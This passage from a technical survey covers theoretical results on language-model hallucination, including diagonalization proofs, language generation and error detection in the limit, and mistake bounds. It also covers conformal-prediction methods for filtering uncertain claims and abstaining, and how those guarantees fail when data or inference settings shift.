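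Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion by a different route. They define a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output, and they count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the inputs, then choose the correct answer to each input so that it contradicts the model with the same number:

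| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list now gives at least one wrong answer. When more than two answers are possible, the correct answer to input i can differ from every answer given by models 1 through i. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on input 5 and every later input, and each of the other models also makes infinitely many errors.

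The construction takes a set of models and defines a ground truth that contradicts them. This shows that no training procedure can succeed in every conceivable world, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must err in ours. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model which never answers never hallucinates. But a model which answers any unseen question, they add, will hallucinate in some formal world. For example, a calculator that answers "3 + 8" with 11 hallucinates only in a world where the answer is not 11.

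Their definition also counts abstention as an error, unless "I don't know" is the one correct output. If abstention is always valid, as in Kalai and colleagues' framework, no choice of truth can make an abstention wrong. Their example is a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can answer very little. Research on generation in the limit studies this tension between validity and breadth.

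Diagonalization also does not show how often errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, observe that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. If users send input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, all the inputs after the twentieth together make up about one in a million queries, so a model could fail on every one of them and users would rarely see an error.

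Two later papers, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), repeat the diagonal argument and face the same objections. The second extends it to models with random outputs by counting every output as correct except the model's most likely one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as knowledge bases or human control. Their main theorem gives no error rate, so it is weak support for this advice, which may still be sensible. They accept that the theorem does not apply to models that get information from sources besides training examples, such as a search engine. Their point about computation is more concrete. No program can correctly answer every question of first-order logic, for example, so a system that must always answer will sometimes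 be wrong.

Suzuki and colleagues go further and prove that errors can be made arbitrarily rare for any ground truth and any distribution of inputs. Their proof uses a program that memorises correct examples and returns a blank for everything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with input length. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples. They also show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. Their result is a good reply to the diagonal argument, which cannot explain the errors people see in practice, but it is not a practical way to remove those errors.

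More text may reduce errors on arbitrary facts only slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many power-law datasets, the share of distinct items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows. If ten times as much text contains eight times as many distinct facts, the singleton rate falls by only a fifth.

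## What can be generated or detected from correct examples alone

A separate line of theory assumes an endless supply of text and studies what a learner can eventually achieve. The learner sees only correct examples, like a language model whose training text contains no falsehoods. Some algorithm always reaches a point after which everything it produces is valid. In most cases, however, no algorithm can also cover everything that is valid, or tell whether another model makes errors. Both become possible, at least in theory, if the learner also sees examples labelled as errors.

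### The game

In this theory, a "language" is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats each language as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true in that world.

An adversary and an algorithm play a game with a countable list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K appears eventually. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is K, so it can't check directly whether a string belongs to K. It also gets no feedback on whether its outputs are right. An output outside K is an error, which most papers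 on the subject call a hallucination.

In 1967, Mark Gold set the original task of identifying K "in the limit". After each new string, the algorithm guesses a candidate, and it succeeds if every guess from some finite step onward is K. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) replaced identification with generation. The algorithm now outputs a string the adversary has not yet shown, and it succeeds if every output from some finite step onward is in K.

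In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections allow identification. Each language L in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any smaller candidate within L. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the algorithm can guess L, because K cannot be a smaller language within L. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. An algorithm can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If K is the multiples of 6, the guess is correct by the time 6 appears.

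### Generation without identification

Now let the candidates be the set of all integers and every "tail" {a, a+1, a+2, …}. Any finite set of integers fits inside some tail, so the set of all integers has no tell-tale. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a somewhat larger collection of arithmetic progressions for the same argument.

The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2 and continues upward. K may be the tail from 0, so a successful algorithm has to guess that tail at some point. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upward from where it left off until the algorithm guesses the tail from −1. The adversary then shows −2, and so on. If the algorithm ever stops making these guesses, the adversary keeps counting upward, and K is a tail that the algorithm never settles on. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every integer, so K is the set of all integers, yet the algorithm has guessed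 a tail infinitely many times.

Generation from the same collection is easy. The algorithm outputs one more than the largest number it has seen. Every candidate that contains a number also contains the next one, so the output is valid from the first step, although the algorithm never identifies K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm generates in the limit from every countable collection of languages. Their method uses "critical" candidates, which fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits them. Simply staying with the first candidate that fits the examples fails when a candidate earlier than K contains all of K and more, because no correct example can rule that candidate out.

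1. K has some position z on the list. Each earlier candidate that lacks part of K drops out when the adversary shows a string from the missing part. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so after some finite step K lies inside all the earlier ones that remain. K is then critical and stays critical.
2. Of any two critical candidates, the later one lies inside the earlier one, by definition.
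3. At step t, the algorithm finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs an unseen string from it. Once K is critical and t has reached z, this candidate is either K or a language inside K, so the output is valid.

The algorithm gets no signal that this point has come.

### Validity and breadth

A generator can produce only valid outputs and still cover very little of K. In the integer example, the adversary can show 10, then 1,000, then 100,000, and fill in the gaps along the way. The algorithm that adds one to the largest number shown so far outputs 11, 1,001 and 100,001, which are all valid but make up a vanishing share of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has the same weakness, since it may move to ever smaller languages inside K. They asked whether any algorithm could avoid this.

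Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered no for a strict definition of breadth, under which the strings a model could output must eventually be exactly the unseen strings of K. No generator can achieve this for a collection that does not allow identification, provided that a program can decide which strings the generator could output. Models that write one token at a time meet this condition, even when they call a code interpreter. The idea of the proof is that an algorithm could identify K by comparing such a generator's possible outputs with each candidate, string by string, and settling on the first match.

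Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a collection for which no generator has breadth in this sense. Later papers extended that result to every collection that violates a variant of Angluin's condition. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that breadth is still impossible for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, even if they are allowed to miss a finite number of strings.

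Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, ask for a share of K instead of all of it. Put the strings of K in a fixed order, and let O be the set of all strings that the algorithm ever outputs. The lower density of O in K is

lim inf |O ∩ {first N strings of K}| / N, as N → ∞.

The lower density uses lim inf, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning as N grows. The upper density uses lim sup, the highest such level. The two can differ widely. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values.

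Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm is valid in the limit, and its output has lower density at least 1/2 for every countable collection, up from 1/8 in their earlier work. No algorithm can guarantee more, even if it knows K, because the adversary can show about half the strings before the algorithm gets to them. The bound therefore exists because the algorithm may not repeat the adversary's strings. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, show that the density can reach 1 if any fixed fraction of outputs, however small, may be repeats.

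These positive results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because density depends on everything the algorithm outputs over an infinite run, while Kalavasis and colleagues consider what it could output at a single moment. A deployed model is closer to the second case, but users don't need it to be able to produce every true statement.

High density can also be easy to achieve. Suppose the adversary shows only 10% of K. An algorithm that eventually stops making errors can then guarantee a density of only 5%. Strauss and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee 90% if it may keep making errors at a frequency that tends to zero. It can do this by outputting the next string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not, at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This adds at most 19 errors in the first million steps and eventually reaches every string that the adversary withholds,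 but it doesn't reach the thousandth string on the list until step 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Detecting errors automatically

Karbasi and colleagues add a second set to the game, the set G of all strings a language model can output. A detector receives the strings of K one at a time, as before, and can check whether any string is in G. At each step it reports whether G contains an error. It succeeds if its reports are correct from some finite step onward, for every K in the collection, every G and every order of examples. Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when the collection allows identification.

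Detection can fail when the correct set K may be either all the integers or a tail, meaning every integer from some point upward. Suppose the model can output any integer, and the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. If K is the tail from 0, then −1 is an error, so the detector must eventually report errors. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upward until the detector reports errors again, then shows −2, and so on. In the end K is the set of all integers and the model makes no errors, but the detector has reported errors infinitely many times. Detection fails here because a statement missing from the examples may be false or may not have appeared yet.

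The general proof converts each kind of algorithm into the other.

- **From identification to detection.** Take the identifier's current guess for K and go through the first t strings on a list of all possible strings. Report an error if any of them is in G but outside the guess. Once the guess is K, the report is right as soon as the list reaches the model's first error, and if there is no error the detector never reports one.
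- **From detection to identification.** Take each of the first t candidates that fit the examples, and run the detector on it as if it were a model's output set. Guess the first candidate in which the detector finds no errors. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack part of K, and the detector rules out those that contain K and more. K itself passes both tests.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the collection of languages consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. The greatest-common-divisor rule identifies every language in that collection, so a detector exists by their own theorem. The proof does not depend on the example.

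The theorem concerns a model's whole output set. For one fixed response, a trivial detector succeeds in the limit by calling the response an error until it appears among the examples. This detector is useless in practice because it rejects every true statement it has not yet seen.

### Adding labelled errors

In a second version of the game, the adversary lists every possible string and labels each as in K or not. The detector now only has to check whether G contains any string labelled as outside K. Any error the model can make eventually appears on the list, and if the model can make none, the detector never raises an alarm. This works for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues use an argument of Gold's to show that the same labels also make breadth possible. An algorithm can guess the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far, because a candidate that contains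 K and other strings is now ruled out when one of those other strings appears with its label. Once the guess is K, the algorithm can generate from all of it.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, particularly labelled errors, is "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. They see this as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's responses to train it further. The experiments they review are consistent with their conclusion. In one from 2023, a classifier trained on a language model's internal states, with sentences labelled true or false, did much better than methods based on the model's probabilities.

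Labelled errors contain information that no amount of correct text can supply, but the detector in the proof recognises an error only after someone has labelled that exact string. Practical detectors, such as verifiers trained on labelled reasoning, have to generalise from a limited number of labels to new errors, which the theorem does not cover. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

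Outside the game, labels are not always necessary. Other information can replace them. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a result in which the learner also sees a trace of the computation by which a machine accepts each string. This makes identification possible throughout the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard classification of formal grammars. The theorem also does not rule out a detector that is right most of the time. SelfCheckGPT (2023) uses no labels. It samples several responses and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error. Its usefulness depends on how well it works on average, which the game does not cover.

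### Counting the errors

An algorithm that is valid in the limit may first make a million errors. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) bounds the number of errors rather than the time of the last one. For a finite collection of N languages, its algorithm makes at most log₂ N errors, which is at most 19 for a million languages.

Each of the N candidates starts with a weight of 1. For each unseen string, the algorithm adds up the weights of the candidates that contain it, and it outputs the string with the largest total. The adversary then shows its next string. Candidates that lack the adversary's string have their weight set to zero, and those that contain it but lack the algorithm's string have their weight doubled. Because the algorithm chose the string with the largest total, the doubling never adds more weight than the zeroing removes, so the combined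 weight of all candidates never exceeds N. Each error doubles the weight of the true language K, so after M errors that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed N.

The last error can still come very late. If two languages share exactly n strings, the adversary can show those first and force an error at step n + 1, even if that is the algorithm's only error. For infinite collections, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with K's position on the list, but the algorithm may take longer to stop making them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any algorithm that matches the best earlier guarantees on when errors stop must make a number of errors proportional to that position.

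In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study collections of languages too large to list, for which errors may never stop. One of their examples is an infinite tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. Once the adversary shows one string from a node, the node's other strings are safe outputs. When the adversary shows the last of them, the algorithm has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other one. This strategy forces errors forever, but their rate tends to zero, falling from 2% after 100 nodes (100 errors in 5,050 steps) to 0.2% after 1,000 nodes.

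For every rate β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection from which an algorithm can generate with error rate β but no lower. They also construct collections that pair each such rate with each density up to 1/2, and in these collections accepting more errors does not increase breadth. In the most extreme case, the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, the adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

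This hierarchy has less bearing on real models than its title suggests. All computer programs can be listed, so the languages they can recognise form a countable collection. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that, for any such collection, a generator with unlimited computation eventually stops making errors. The lower bound in the previous section, which comes from finite training data, better explains observed error rates.

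All these results assume that the examples come from one of the candidates. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop that assumption and draw examples from an arbitrary distribution. For every algorithm, there is then some distribution on which it errs at least 99% of the time, at infinitely many sample sizes. When the collection of candidates is finite, the chance of an error can fall exponentially with the number of examples under a fairly mild condition, that the distribution can produce every string in at least one candidate. However, any new string that the distribution could produce counts as a valid output, even if it restates a misconception from the training text.

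### How far the results apply to language models

Kalavasis and colleagues found similar results when examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution over K instead of presented in a worst-case order. Collections that cannot be identified in the game still cannot be identified in this setting. For some distributions, any algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of making wrong guesses forever. Generation without breadth still works, and the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

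The absence of time limits is a bigger problem. Real models have a maximum response length, so there are finitely many possible responses and finitely many possible sets of true ones. Identification is always possible for a finite collection of sets, so the impossibility theorem does not strictly apply to any real model. A detector could wait until every true response had appeared. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens, so no detector will ever see more than a tiny fraction of the true ones. The infinite game is therefore a reasonable approximation of a real detector's situation.

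Most of this work also ignores how much computation is needed. Panigrahi and colleagues note that researchers have largely asked what is computable at all, and call for a theory of what is feasible. The game also simplifies truth, because K never changes, while a statement about who is president can be true one year and false the next. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate. Their game has no prompts, although whether a real response is valid usually depends on the question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan did extend their generation theorem to prompts.

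Karbasi and colleagues reply that these simplifications strengthen a negative result. Their detector has unlimited time and computing power, clean data and a sharp line between true and false. If it still fails, they argue, detection in the real world should be even harder. This argument is persuasive for the simplifications that help the detector, but others make its task harder than a real one. The detector must succeed for every K in the collection and every possible model, with no information besides the examples. A developer who can look facts up and wants to catch most of one particular model's errors has an easier problem.

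Assuming unlimited time and perfect labels strengthens the negative results about detection, but it also limits what the positive results show about practice. The theorem about labelled errors is therefore weak evidence that a practical amount of expert feedback will be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that real language models rely heavily on statistical patterns in text, and they use their generation theorem to argue only that valid generation does not, in principle, require such patterns.

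## Filtering and abstaining with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how often a system gives its users a wrong answer, without changing the model. It uses a small calibration set, sometimes fewer than a hundred labelled cases, to choose a threshold for which answers, or which parts of an answer, the system shows to users. The guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

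### The ranking argument

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. For each calibration question, the score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration questions and accepts an error level α of 10%. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, it returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

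The returned set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%, for the following reason.

1. The correct answer to the new question also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Together with the calibration scores, this makes 100 scores.
2. Exchangeability makes every order of these scores equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
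3. The new score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. The chance of this is 90/100.

With n calibration cases and an error level of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The probability that the set contains the correct answer, known as the coverage, is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no scores are tied. An error level of 10% requires at least 9 calibration cases, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

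The proof requires no assumption about the model's quality. A poor model gets a high threshold, so its sets contain many answers and give the user little information.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions. If the questions are independent, the coverage from a particular set of 99 has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A developer who happens to draw an easy calibration set will unknowingly get a threshold that is too low.

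### Deleting uncertain claims

An open-ended question has too many possible answers for a system to list the plausible ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead applies the ranking argument to the claims within a single answer. The procedure for 99 calibration prompts and an error level of 10% is as follows.

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
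2. Each claim receives a confidence score. The most effective score in their tests comes from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many of them contain the claim.
3. People mark the claims in the calibration answers as true or false. For each calibration prompt, the developer finds the lowest threshold above which all claims are true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
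4. The developer takes the 90th smallest of these 99 thresholds.
5. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below this value, and a language model merges the rest into a text.

Suppose a calibration answer makes four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the extra samples, and the last two are false. Its threshold is 2, the highest count among its false claims. By the ranking argument, a new answer's threshold is at or below the calibrated value with a probability of at least 90%, and when it is, no false claim survives. The guarantee covers the whole filtered answer, so one surviving false claim counts as a failure. It holds only if the merging step neither adds nor drops claims.

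Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels from earlier studies. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. For mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

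In GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the statements about his newspaper, books and teaching. Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts that a model will often get arbitrary facts like a date of birth wrong.

Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data into calibration and test halves. The average result closely matched the target, but results varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test half contained only 25 answers.

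The choice of score affects how much the filter deletes but not whether the guarantee holds. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then be as likely to delete a true claim as a false one. Whatever the score, the filter can only delete claims, so it cannot add a missing fact or correct a wrong one.

### Abstaining from whole answers

A filter can also accept or reject an answer as a whole. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij et al., 2024), the model writes one main answer and ten further samples. The score is the number of samples that the model itself judges to agree with the main answer. The system gives the main answer if the score is at least λ and abstains otherwise.

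Raising λ can only reduce the number of wrong answers. The developer therefore picks the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where L(λ) is the share of calibration prompts that still receive a wrong answer. With 99 prompts and α at 10%, at most 9 may do so. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the new prompt also gets a wrong answer, which would make 10 in 100.

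Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Such errors make the system abstain more often, but the guarantee still holds because they also occur in the calibration set. If 10 of the 99 calibration prompts received unanimous wrong answers, no value of λ up to ten would meet the condition, and the system would have to abstain on every prompt.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro. The questions in one dataset, Temporal Sequences, are about when a person could have visited a place, given the rest of their day, and the model's answers are often long. With 3,200 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the agreement score gave an error rate of 6.5% and an abstention rate of 11%. Using the answer's probability as the score gave an error rate of 8.4% and an abstention rate of 22%. The probability of a text depends heavily on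 its length, so it is a poor indicator of whether a long answer is correct. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

The error rates depend on the method used to mark answers automatically. For Temporal Sequences, a standard measure of word overlap misclassified 45 of 100 hand-checked answers. The researchers replaced it with a similarity rating from the language model and chose a cut-off that left 4 mistakes. By the same formula, the true error rate is on average at most 5 percentage points above the measured one, so a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 15%.

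The formula bounds the error rate on average over calibration sets. A developer may prefer a bound that holds for 95% of calibration sets, but the simplest such bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires a much larger safety margin. That margin is about 12 percentage points with 99 calibration prompts, which makes a 10% target unreachable, and about 2 points with 3,200. Sharper inequalities reduce the margin, and in these experiments the best of them performed almost as well as the formula once the calibration set was large.

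Both kinds of bound apply to errors as a share of all prompts, including those on which the system abstains. A system that abstains on 80 of 100 prompts and answers 10 of the other 20 wrongly meets the 10% target, even though half of its answers are wrong. A bound on the error rate among answered prompts is more useful to someone who needs to trust the answers, but it requires a different method.

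### Averages over topics

A guarantee of 90% coverage is called marginal when it holds on average over all prompts. Suppose 80% of prompts ask about well-known people and 20% about obscure ones. If the filtered answers are free of false claims 98% of the time for the well-known people and 58% for the obscure ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58, or 90%. The guarantee holds, but someone who asks only about obscure people gets a false claim in 42% of the answers.

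A conditional guarantee would hold for each prompt separately. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) cites an earlier theorem showing that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method with exact coverage for every prompt has to return vacuous results, which here means deleting nearly everything. A new prompt usually doesn't appear in the calibration set, so the developer has no evidence that the model behaves the same way on it as on the prompts in the set.

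The simplest way to get guarantees for groups of prompts is to calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs enough labelled prompts of its own, and a prompt may belong to several groups. Cherian and colleagues instead make the threshold a function g of the prompt's features and fit it by quantile regression. If a calibration prompt's own threshold is S, the loss is 0.9 · (S − g) when g is too low and 0.1 · (g − S) when g is too high.

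To see why this works, suppose g is a single constant. Raising g slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 times the increase for each prompt whose threshold is above g, and raises it by 0.1 times the increase for each prompt whose threshold is below. These changes cancel when 10% of the prompts have thresholds above g, which gives the ordinary conformal threshold. If g has a separate constant for each topic, the changes cancel within every topic. To make the guarantee exact for a finite sample, the method also includes the new prompt in the regression, trying possible values for its unknown threshold, and randomises the cut-off slightly.

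Cherian and colleagues compared this method with a single threshold on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by page views and counted a biography as correct if at most three false claims remained after filtering. With a single threshold, coverage was substantially lower for people with few page views, about whom the training data probably contained little. The regression brought every group close to the target by deleting more claims about rarely viewed people and fewer about famous ones. This protection extends only to groups the developer has defined, so if people are grouped by page views, coverage may still fall short for a profession on which the model is unusually inaccurate.

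High levels can also remove too much text. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at the 90% level deleted almost the whole answer, while filtering at 63% kept nearly all of it. Their second method chooses a level for each prompt, aiming to retain at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. The guarantee is then that the reported levels are calibrated, so among answers with a reported level between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim. Calibration can also hold within each group.

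On a set of medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. These are low for medical advice, but they give users a reason to check the answers. Better confidence scores let the filter keep more claims at the same probability level. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores and raised the average share of claims retained at the 90% level from 24% to 39%. "True" has a limited meaning in these results, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written some of the reference answers.

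### Empty answers and mismatched calibration data

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success under the usual measure of factuality. Suppose a filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 34 of the remaining 40 are entirely true. The measured factuality is 94%, but only 85% of the answers that still contain claims are entirely true.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, propose measures that expose this. They report the share of answers that are not empty and the factuality of those answers alone. They also measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question, and how often filtering makes a sufficient answer insufficient. Their systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives reference text along with the question. The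 experiments assume that this text always contains what the model needs, so they do not test failures of retrieval.

The study covers biographies, competition mathematics and questions from Google users. It uses open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. At high factuality targets, filtering removed a large share of the true claims with every scoring method and left many answers empty. The guarantee still held, but the answers were often of little use.

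Chen and colleagues then violated the exchangeability assumption by calibrating the filter on GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled and testing it on Qwen3-4B's answers to prompts from the same three datasets. Factuality often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. With some scoring methods, factuality stayed above the target, but only because the filter deleted many more true claims. These methods behaved differently with Llama and SmolLM2 models.

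Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, known as distractors. Factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose. The test is severe because it used only false claims that a language model classified as ones it might have written. It shows that the threshold has no safety margin for a new kind of error, but not how often such claims occur in use.

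Adding distractors to the calibration set restored factuality to the target level when their share was at least as high as in the test set. With 10% distractors in the calibration set and 25% in the test set, factuality remained far below the target. The stricter threshold that restored factuality also left many more answers empty.

An entailment model judges whether one text supports another. DeBERTa, an entailment model with 184 million parameters, scored claims as well as or better than much larger language models that rated their confidence in each claim. Chen and colleagues report that it used more than 100 times less computation, but their estimates imply about 30 times less than a single rating by gpt-oss-20b, or about 150 times less if the system averages five ratings. Larger language models did not reliably give better scores. These results depend on having a good reference text,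 because an entailment model scores a claim by comparing it with that text.

### The same model with different settings

Exchangeability can fail even when neither the model nor the questions change. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. They also set a temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities are concentrated on its most likely answers. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight models with between 1.5 and about 7 billion parameters, at three levels of precision and four temperatures.

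Their audit used four benchmarks with fixed answer options and a coverage target of 90%. The table gives averages over the eight models when the system ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The last two columns give the results when calibration used any of the other eleven combinations of settings.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
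|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Pooling the calibration data from all twelve combinations did not solve the problem, as it gave 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

Temperature alone can cause such a drop. Suppose that at a temperature of 2 the correct answer is half as probable as the model's top answer. At a temperature of 0.5, this ratio is raised to the fourth power, so the correct answer is only a sixteenth as probable. A threshold set at the higher temperature may then exclude it. The top answer is the same at both temperatures, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change. When the threshold is set at a low temperature and used at a high one, the sets tend to become too large instead.

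Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem alone. Their main averages do not establish this for quantization, because they include calibration settings that also differ in temperature. However much each contributes, a developer who controls the system should calibrate it with exactly the settings that users will get, and recalibrate when those settings change.

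### Repairs and their assumptions

If only the mix of prompts changes, a developer can reweight the calibration cases. Each case is weighted by how frequent its type of prompt is in use, divided by how frequent that type is in the calibration set. If 80 of 100 calibration prompts are about well-known people and 20 are about obscure ones, but users ask about both equally often, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cases at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new prompt, and the method treats the new prompt's score as infinite.

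Reweighting assumes that a given prompt has the same correct answers, and leads to the same distribution of scores, in both settings. It also requires at least some calibration prompts of every kind that users send. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². The 100 prompts in the example are equivalent to about 64 equally weighted prompts.

The developer also has to know the weights, which is easy for two topics. But Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, regard estimating them directly from free text as infeasible. Their method first converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It then trains a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from unlabelled prompts in the new domain, and derives the weights from the classifier's probabilities.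 It replaces the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, because a single unusual prompt could otherwise force the system to return every possible answer.

Lin and colleagues tested the method with 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. With standard conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

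Its guarantee is weaker than the standard one. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap, which depends on how much the distribution of scores changes when a calibration case and the new case are swapped. The gap is zero under exchangeability and small if prompts with similar meanings lead to similar scores. But measuring it requires labelled answers from the new domain, so the theorem doesn't give a developer a coverage figure to rely on.

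To handle changes in settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the highest resulting threshold. This restored 90% coverage for nearly every model and benchmark in their main test, but made the prediction sets larger. The proof assumes that the settings in use are on the developer's list, so a customer whose provider changes the settings without notice cannot rely on it.

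New labels allow a system to recalibrate during use. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Their method bounds the error rate among the inputs the model answers. It tests a series of thresholds on labelled cases, starting with the strictest, and stops when it can no longer show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below the target. For example, if the target is 10% and the model answers 100 labelled cases at a given threshold, that threshold passes only if at most 5 of the answers are wrong.

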